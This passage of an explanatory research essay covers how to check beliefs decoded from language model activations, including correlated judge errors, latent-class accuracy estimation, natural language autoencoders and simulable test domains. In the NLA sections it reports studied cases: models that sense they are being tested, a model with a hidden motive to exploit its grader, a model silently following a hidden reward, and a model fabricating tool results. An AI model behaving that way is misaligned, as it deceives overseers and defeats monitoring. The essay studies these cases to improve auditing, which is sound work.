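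Researchers have much more evidence about agreement between the answers of different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the other (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

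*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models. Three leading models from different companies each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Question difficulty, as measured by the errors of weaker models, explained almost none of the correlation among the leading models. Ten weaker models and prompts had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges.

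A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Some errors arose because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models did not have. A council report that omits the age of the pipes could mislead every reader in the same way.

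A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers that members of a graduate course had collected, mostly from models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across comparisons. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of difficult science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. A smaller model in the family was this consistent on fewer questions, and its consistent answers were wrong less often (36%). These models are no longer current, but the results are a reason not to treat repeated readings from one probe as separate confirmations.

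Some of this evidence may overstate the dependence between models. Two models can choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, even if they have nothing in common except the question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then examines what predicts the remaining shared failures among 38 models.

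Their predictor came from data compression. If two texts share patterns, a program can compress them together into less space than it needs to compress them separately. Pairs of models whose open-ended responses shared fewer such patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten groups of tests, after adjustment for the models' ability and how similar their responses were in meaning. The relationship was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22) but had the same sign in all ten groups. When the researchers adjusted only for ability, differences in the responses' meaning predicted almost nothing about shared errors. So models can differ visibly without sharing fewer errors, and the same is probably true of decoding methods.

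Agreement can also work well. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that the majority answer of several independently trained models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution. It identifies weak correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition.

### From several models to several readers of one

These results don't transfer directly to readers of a single model. For the accuracy question, readers of one model should usually do worse than separate models, because they all inherit that model's mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) illustrates the difference with a panel of 21 model-prompt combinations. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues also found that two copies of a model trained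 with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 across different models. Several probes that differ only in their random starting weights could be at least as redundant.

On the attribution question, the methods' errors could be more or less correlated than in these studies. The model's factual mistakes no longer count as errors, which removes one major source of correlation. Methods can also use quite different evidence, such as activations, written answers and the effects of steering, and the gains from Liu and colleagues' mixture suggest that this can help. But the methods may still share training statements and labellers. None of these studies measured how often several methods misreport the same belief, so an effective number of two or three independent methods is only a rough starting point for the town.

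### Readers that differ in data and mechanism

The obvious remedy is to choose decoding methods with as few common sources of error as possible. The auditor might train one probe on facts about cities and another on past infrastructure projects, with different people labeling each set. A third method could use no probe and infer the model's expectation from the budgets and tap tests the model recommends. Adding more probes of a similar kind is less promising, since Canavan and colleagues' groups of 128 or 256 unsupervised probes were not reliable across datasets.

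This remedy assumes that the chosen differences affect the relevant errors. When Hossain and colleagues compared two prompt styles on their main dataset, judges given the same style shared no more errors than judges given different styles. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones worked better, raising the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, with an effective number of only 1.4. An auditor who replaces a good probe with a poor one for variety may therefore reduce overall accuracy.

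### Measuring shared errors on known cases

Another remedy is to measure the correlation instead of guessing it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The auditor could use past changes to water treatment with known outcomes for the accuracy question, but planted beliefs would suit the attribution question better.

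Suppose two readers are each wrong on 10 of 100 known cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one case, but with a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on five or six. A hundred cases can therefore reveal serious dependence, though not measure it precisely. With only two readers, the auditor can skip the correlation and count how often the readers were right when they agreed.

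The known cases may contain mistakes, because some attempts to plant a belief will have failed. Hossain and colleagues reversed between 1% and 10% of their labels at random, and the estimated correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226. A failed planting would do more damage than a random reversal, because every faithful reader would report that the belief was absent and the auditor would wrongly count this as a shared error.

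A single average can also hide errors shared by only a few judges. Hossain and colleagues describe cases where a small group of judges fails together while the rest do not. The average correlation can then fall even as majority verdicts become less reliable. Examining each pair of readers, and the statements on which several fail, is better than relying on the effective number alone.

All of this assumes that the decoding methods share errors on the new forecast about as often as they did on the known cases. If every method handles settled facts well but fails on forecasts that require several steps, the known cases will make the methods look more accurate and more independent than they are.

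### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Medical researchers often have to assess diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them against. Researchers who collect labels from crowds of volunteers face the same problem. Dawid and Skene published a widely used solution in 1979, which estimates the accuracy of each test or volunteer from the pattern of agreement between them, without knowing the correct answers.

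A simple version shows how this is possible. Suppose true and false statements are equally common and errors are symmetric and independent. If two readers have accuracies *a* and *b*, they agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Three readers form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of statements, then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64, so the readers are either all 90% accurate or all 10% accurate. Both solutions fit because readers that are usually wrong agree as often as readers that are usually right. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses between them by assuming that the majority is usually right.

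The medical version doesn't assume that illness and health are equally common. For three tests, it gives the probability that all are positive as

π × *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃ + (1 − π) × *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃,

where π is the share of people who are ill, each *s* is the chance that a test detects the illness, and each *f* is the chance of a false alarm. Similar equations cover the other combinations of results. The multiplication within each group requires *conditional independence*, meaning that once we know whether a person is ill, one test's result tells us nothing more about another's.

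If that assumption fails, the method mistakes shared errors for accuracy. Here is what the simple version would conclude about three readers that are really 90% accurate:

| Error correlation | Agreement between each pair | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95.3% |
| 0.9 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) reports the same bias in simulations of four medical tests, two of which had correlated results among ill patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, the standard method overestimated the share of ill patients that the correlated tests detected, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and in some cases by about 40. Common statistical checks identified the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and 50% to 65% of the time they wrongly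 suggested that the other two tests were correlated.

Knowing the common causes in advance helps. For example, two tests for the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis both depend on how many antibodies the patient has produced, so researchers can allow for a correlation between their results. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated such cases and found that estimates improved substantially when the model included the right pairs of correlated tests. When the pairs had to be inferred from the data, the model did reasonably well if only ill patients' results were correlated, but often failed to converge on an answer in more complex cases. Allowing for every possible correlation doesn't solve this, because the extra unknowns can leave too little data for a unique estimate (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe,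 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*).

Language models resemble the difficult cases. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts create correlations between most pairs of models, and proposes a method that represents those correlations. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes no assumption about how the errors depend on one another, so it can give only upper and lower bounds on the quantities of interest. In Kohli's experiments, the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

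Better statistics can't remove a further difficulty with decoded beliefs. The method estimates how well the readers track whatever makes them agree, which in medicine is usually the disease. Several probes could agree because they all track the truth, the model's belief or what a competent engineer would say, and their estimated accuracies would look equally good in each case.

The auditor therefore has to choose a second reader that would probably disagree if a particular rival explanation were true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the second reader would agree 90% of the time if the first reading were correct. If the first reader were only following surface wording, a second one trained on quite different sentences might agree 50% of the time, so agreement would raise the probability that the first reading is correct from 50% to 64%. If both had learned from engineers' labels and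 the first were following an engineer's verdict, the second might agree 85% of the time, so agreement would raise the probability only to 51%. A second reader trained on planted beliefs that contradict the engineers would be a much better check.

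## Beliefs decoded as free text and the reconstruction test

A truth probe only scores statements that someone gives it. The town's auditor thought of lead, but the model may instead predict that the new chemical will corrode copper pipes, and a probe won't reveal that until someone writes the statement down. A reader that describes activations in ordinary language doesn't need to be given statements, but it produces far more claims than a probe does, and many are as hard to check as the original reading about lead.

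*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reader of this kind, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The NLA has a built-in test, in which a second model tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone.

### From activations to text and back

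An NLA consists of two models, both based on copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text, inserted into its prompt as if they were a word, and writes a short description of them. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and outputs a list of numbers, one for each original activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when these numbers are close to the original activations and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

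The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output the average activations would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the two averages are 0.15 and 0.50, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

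This score doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses, which gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They started rewarding good reconstructions only after this step, with a penalty for straying far from the original style. The descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about another, and the later training has to correct them.

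### Finding what nobody thought to ask

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. They doubt that any question about the activations would have led them to these examples. An unprompted description is also better evidence than an answer, because a reader that is asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can guess.

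The researchers used other methods to back up other findings. In one test, a rigged tool gave 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model output the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Both the NLA's descriptions and a separate method that traces how internal features influence the output suggested that the model had computed 491 beforehand. In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned both versions into activations with the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when it was steered in a random direction. However, the original behaviour was fragile and depended on small details of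 the prompt.

It is harder to check whether a model believes it is being tested when it doesn't say so. As with the belief about lead, nobody can look up the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any of them referred to a test. They then changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. The measure was higher on tests than in real use, rose when they steered the model towards awareness, fell when they steered it away, and generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

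These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If one description in 1,000 mistakenly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only for comparisons.

In another test, an AI agent investigated a model with a hidden motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. The NLA helped, but most of the investigations still failed. For the town, an NLA might be most useful for suggesting that the auditor look at copper. The auditor could then test that belief with paraphrases and steering.

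### Why a good reconstruction does not validate the text

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify activations well enough for a model to rebuild them without describing them correctly. Their example describes activations as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The words identify the activations, and the reconstructor may need nothing more. The claim about softening bad news could then be removed, or replaced by a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the reconstruction score.

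A description of the town's model might similarly read "advice on water treatment in a town with old pipes; expects lead to rise". The first half could be enough to reconstruct most of the activations. Changing "rise" to "stay flat" would affect the score only as much as it changed the reconstruction, regardless of which version was true.

Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to the tests for awareness. The three manipulations show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but it could be a representation of how artificial the prompt looks rather than a belief about being in a test, since both explanations predict the same readings.

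Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that the reconstructor favours true claims. But the effect was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text, not about what the model was thinking. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the topic, and that true claims do well because they are usually closest.

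### True descriptions against near misses

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The test used the reconstructor to turn two competing descriptions into activations, then chose the description whose activations were closer to the real ones. This set-up favours the NLA because a human auditor, unlike the reconstructor, hasn't trained alongside the verbalizer and can't compare a description with the activations directly.

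The verbalizer's descriptions beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had another model rewrite each description to make one, two or four of its claims false, while leaving the rest almost word for word. The originals beat these fluent rewrites in only 56% to 64% of comparisons. They won 60% against rewrites with one false claim, but because this figure came from just 35 conversations, its margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

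On the scale used for the other checks, a 60% success rate is a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the auditor considers the descriptions "lead will rise" and "lead will stay flat" equally likely, a reconstruction result that favors one of them raises its probability from 50% to 60%.

The geometry explains why the judge did so badly. The reconstruction already misses the real activations by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing a single word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, mostly at right angles to that error, so the error barely changes. Similarly, someone 22 kilometres from home who walks 1.6 kilometres sideways ends up only about 22.06 kilometres away. One rival description differed from the original only by replacing "trademark" with "copyright", and edits of this kind raised the error by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true raised it by 1.78 degrees,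 so the score penalised harmless rewording more than a one-word change that made the description false.

Two limitations affect how to read the 60%. Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true, but NLAs often invent details. When the original claim was false, neither description was right, which probably pushed the result towards 50%. The rivals also differed only on points that a reader could check against the conversation, such as which area of law the user had asked about. No one has run the same test on claims about what a model expects or intends, and the reconstructor could do better or worse on those.

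### Changing claims one at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited individual claims in descriptions from a released NLA for the same small model. Reconstructions from these descriptions scored 0.84 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of these changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse.

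The 2% is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activations were known to contain it. Even if the audit missed specific claims just as often, the true share would be only about 7%. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, so the verbalizer apparently added details that the activations didn't contain.

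A second experiment used small artificial texts, for which Dingeto knew exactly what each set of activations should represent. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*, which were false wording that the reconstructor learned to rely on. A separately trained reconstructor could not use most of this wording, though it could still use the true claims.

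Private codes seem to be less of a problem in the released NLAs, so the main danger for an auditor is a description that is wrong when read as ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little damage to the reconstruction. Denamganaï found that a typical rewrite by another model did only about 2% as much damage as substituting the description of a different conversation.

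More training on the same objective doesn't appear to fix this. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started one NLA from deliberately implausible guesses about the text. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA with a normal start. Yet an automated judge found fewer than 1% of the first NLA's claims plausible. Even in the normal NLA, plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as training improved the reconstruction. These figures come from a small model, and in Anthropic's larger ones the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

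As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the studied model itself so that a simple probe can always read certain chosen content from its activations. The probe can then check the verbalizer's claims. On a small language model, an independent probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82 without this training. When an adversary edited the descriptions to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51. But someone has to choose the content before training, so the method loses much of the advantage of free text, which can mention things nobody thought to look for.

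### Does the reader add anything to the documents?

Because a verbalizer is a capable language model, it might recover the council's documents from the activations, reason about water chemistry on its own, and report its own conclusion as the model's. This rival explanation hardly applies to a linear probe.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods for putting activations into words. The questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input text. With Llama 3.1-8B as both the studied model and the reader, the better method answered 64% correctly, the same score the model got when it saw only the original text. With Ministral-8B, the text alone did better, by 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues also reconstructed much of the input text from the activations. On several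 kinds of question, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as those of the activation readers.

Li and colleagues then created cases where the reader and the studied model knew different things. The descriptions often reflected the reader's knowledge. Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but an NLA's verbalizer is also a full language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer things that the activations don't contain.

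The auditor can test for this by giving a strong model the council's documents, without any activations, and asking it what the town's model probably expects. If the strong model also answers "lead will rise", the NLA's description adds little evidence about the town's model in particular. A description that goes against what the documents suggest would be more informative, provided the NLA didn't make it up.

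### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays written in English, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. These facts help a model predict the next word, but chatbots get little training in reporting them. The researchers knew the correct answers and asked each question in 32 ways, giving Qwen either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations on that text. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions.

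This is better evidence than the earlier benchmarks, because the descriptions added something to what the same model could report from the text. But a stronger reader might not need them. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, which left less for an NLA to add. Anyone who uses an NLA on the town's model should therefore compare it with the best available reader of the documents, not just with the model's own answers.

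Other tests were closer to an auditor's work. In one, Qwen was given clerical tasks with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. They checked whether the NLA's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared for only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

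To make the descriptions more accurate, the researchers also added a short final stage of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and some likely continuations, and the verbalizer was rewarded for true claims and penalised for false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added by steering. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbalizer became vague instead. For example, this version mentioned an "academic event or presentation announcement" that involved Korean, where the ordinary NLA had wrongly named particular universities.

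The judge was instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them. So the training directly improved claims that an auditor could have checked against the text anyway. The training may also make the verbalizer more careful in its claims about what the model believes, but these tests give little evidence of that.

Every test score rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, the NLA's reconstructions kept improving, and it kept getting better at finding secret words in models trained to hide them, but it got worse at identifying a book's period and at describing plausible methods for solving maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that descriptions have limited space, so details that help rebuild the activations may displace details that an auditor would want. An auditor should therefore decide when to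 stop training based on tests with known answers, perhaps including planted beliefs about water systems, rather than on the reconstruction score.

### Predicting what the model would do

In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge tried to tell the same thing from the NLA's description. The score barely rose after the first 100 rounds, and none of the researchers' improvements to the NLA raised it much.

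In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar limit in more natural cases. In one, the model Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. They collected many such edits, including plausible ones that made little difference, and asked another model to predict which edits would change the behaviour.

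The predictor did no better with an NLA than with the conversation alone, and two other tools for reading activations did not help either. This was true for two studied models and for predictors from three companies. The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant information often enough to cancel the gains.

The descriptions almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt targeted by the edit and the behaviour being tested. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under a different prompt. That would make sense if the model computes its response to plastic pipes only when a document mentions them.

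This is a serious gap for an auditor who wants to know whether a belief has consequences. Suppose an NLA's description contains "expects lead to rise". The auditor would also like to know whether the model would stop recommending tap tests if it expected no rise. On the present evidence, the description won't help to predict that, so the auditor has to change the documents or steer the model and see what happens. (Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor do either, because that would have come close to giving it the answer.)

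The belief about lead is also a claim about cause and effect. If a description mentions the new chemical, old pipes and lead, an auditor could easily read it as a forecast that the chemical will release the lead, when it may only be a list of topics in the documents. Karvonen and colleagues studied only the causes of a model's behaviour, and NLAs might state a model's beliefs about causes in the world more often. Still, an auditor should look for an explicit statement that the change will raise lead levels, preferably at several points in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across neighbouring positions are more likely to be true, at least when they concern the input text.

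### Text readers as monitors

Despite the weaknesses of NLAs, Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. It advises reading the descriptions for themes and trying to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's need for monitors that inspect activations directly is becoming more urgent, because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's words may miss more.

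Šekrst and Geld object that the usual advice, to treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, is hardest to follow where it matters most. Researchers could search the training data to explain the Russian replies, but there may be no such record for a model that hides its goals. They propose that each description should separate claims about what the activations represent from claims about what the model is doing with them, and mark the second kind as untested until an experiment supports them. An auditor could use the NLA itself for such an experiment. The auditor would change "lead will rise" to "lead will stay flat" in the description, turn both versions into activations, and steer along the difference to see whether the advice about tap tests and filters changes as expected.

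They would also require more evidence when a mistake would be more serious. A description that mentions lead could justify a few extra tap tests, which are cheap, but abandoning the town's plan would require much stronger evidence.

The absence of a warning should reassure the council even less. An NLA can write hundreds of words about each position it reads, so covering every position in a long document is impractical. It can also miss something at a position it does read. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of the activations right next to those words did not mention the suspicion.

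## Domains where part of the world can be simulated

In a *partly simulable domain*, a program can compute some consequences of a situation, but other causes, inputs or values lie outside the program. The town's water supply is one example. Engineers can model how water flows through the pipes and roughly how fast it corrodes them, but not whether residents will run their taps before drinking. Other domains lie between Othello, where a program covers everything, and the town. Roughly in order of how much a program covers, they include:

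| Domain | What a program can compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Letters from a hidden random process | What an ideal observer should believe after each letter | How a model interprets the task |
| Grid worlds | Positions, objects and best moves | What the agent is trying to achieve |
| Program execution | Every variable, if the inputs are known | Random choices and replies from other systems |
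| Text adventures | Rooms, objects and the results of commands | Anything in the prose that the game doesn't track |
| Orbits | Paths, given masses, positions and speeds | Unseen objects and engine burns |
| Weather | Conditions over the next few days | Small details that instruments miss |
| Water networks | Flow, pressure and approximate corrosion | Undocumented pipes and people's responses |

In these domains, researchers can use a simulator to check parts of a decoded belief directly. But the domains are probably more useful for evaluating the other checks, because researchers who have the answers can count how often right and wrong decoded beliefs pass.

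### Beliefs about a hidden state

A *hidden Markov process* switches at random between unobserved states and emits letters with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose a process starts in state A or B with equal probability. A emits the letter F 80% of the time and B emits it 20% of the time, and after each letter the process switches state with probability 0.1. If the first letter is F, the probability that A emitted it is 0.8. The process may then have switched, so the probability that it is in A now is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. The correct answer is a degree of belief, as it would be for a forecast about lead.

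In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Once the models' predictions had settled, the researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 positions in each sequence to recover the ideal belief, and tested them on another 4,000. At the best layer, the probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the ideal beliefs, depending on the model and process. Control probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs explained almost none.

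Those controls are easy to beat, but the models might still represent only the probabilities of the next letter, which follow from the belief. In one of the four families of processes, these probabilities are equivalent to the belief, so no linear probe could separate them. In two others, the activations predicted the ideal belief better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so this explanation could not account for the result. The researchers also tested sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. Probes still did surprisingly well in three of the four families, so part of the high score came from something simpler than tracking the hidden state.

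When Balcells and colleagues edited the decoded belief by inserting a different one at the last ten positions, in roughly the final third of the layers, the models' predictions moved close to what the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But the edit could have worked through the next-letter probabilities alone, and they leave open whether the rest of the decoded belief affects later predictions.

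### A key, a door and a numbers game

An agent may represent its situation correctly and still act badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a 9×9 text grid. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, probes read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The researchers also used the agent's moves to estimate how much it valued each state.

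The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the chosen move, both calculated from the decoded belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0.2, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where moving up is worth 0 and moving right is worth 1. Moving up has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right has an expected value of 0.36, so if the agent moves right, the gap is 0.44.

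After the model reasoned in writing, its moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief described the grid less accurately. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. On states left out of training, the probes' accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% for the key, from 100% to 88.6% for the door, and from 34.8% to 13.1% for the exact position.

Reasoning may help the model act on what it represents, but the estimates are unreliable. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The prompt showed the whole grid, so the decline in probe accuracy may mean that information about the model's location had become harder to decode at that point, not that the model had lost it.

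Steering the model by pushing its activations along a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. The model's preference could still be changed, since adding a sentence that endorsed its second choice altered its preferred move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it had favoured the original one.

A numbers game gives a similar result with a more exact checker. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model with only 3 million parameters that combines six numbers to reach a target and can return to an earlier position if it gets stuck. For example, if the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and then subtract 75. If it instead multiplies 6 by 75 and adds up the other four numbers, it is left with 450 and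 73, which cannot make 425. A program can label each position as solvable or not before the model has finished.

Probes could predict whether the model's final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that reached about 0.94 by the end of its working. None of the three kinds of direction used to steer the model reliably improved its final answer or its next position, which the checker tested for solvability. In one of the better results, steering corrected 5 of 256 final answers and spoiled 3. In another test, it corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

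This does not show that the model ignores these directions. Someone who becomes more confident of being on the right track won't necessarily find a better move, and may just take longer to turn back. Steering did change how often the model turned back, but without a consistent pattern. Researchers should therefore test for the effects the changed belief would have, which may not include better performance.

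### Programs and moving objects

Program execution offers more varied problems, and a computer can still verify the answers. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single-digit answer, and studied 16 models given the same programs. At every layer, they compared a linear probe with a second method, which moved the activations into a prompt without the program and let the model finish its computation there.

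In the main model, the probe could read the correct answer an average of 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before the first layer where both readers gave it. This average includes only cases where both points existed. An auditor who steers at the first layer where a probe works may therefore intervene before the model can use the information.

The researchers also wrote the same calculation either as a loop or as a list of separate steps. The probe found the answer at similar depths in both versions, but the model's later layers could use it less often in the version with separate steps. A rewording check could therefore pass when the probe reads the answer and fail when the later layers do, even though the two programs do the same thing.

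Chen and colleagues then built a score from how confident the second reader was and how well the two readers agreed. It separated successful cases from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85, without using the correct answer to the program being judged. This is promising for agreement checks, but a case counted as successful only if both readers also found the correct answer at some layer. Researchers had also trained the probe on programs with known answers, which are not available for the town.

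Physical simulators let researchers check continuous quantities. *RigidBench* (2026) uses one to examine Wan, a video generation model. The simulator recorded the physical state of every object in each frame, and researchers trained probes on Wan's activations and on those of an untrained copy. Position was the only continuous quantity the probes recovered strongly across layers.

Wan may still represent speed in a form the probes missed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) separates a linear probe's error into a part caused by the model's poor predictions and a part caused by the curvature of the physical relationship. In an orbit, the direction of the gravitational force changes as the planet moves, so a linear probe can have a large error even if the model predicts the orbit well.

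The units of the error also matter. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) measures probe errors in degrees and centimetres and compares them with those of a control trained on shuffled targets. For the town, an error in parts per billion of lead would be more useful than a correlation, because the engineer could judge whether an error of that size affects the decision.

### Counting the wrong answers that pass

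Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, reports counts for one check, although the check tests a model's written reasoning and not a probe. The model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, is weak by current standards. It solved school maths problems, and a program turned each written solution into a formula. Hegde then changed one number in the problem, used the formula to predict the new answer, and asked the model the changed question. The solution passed if the model's new answer matched the prediction.

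| Original answer | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 146 | 122 | 54.5% |
| Wrong | 95 | 484 | 16.4% |

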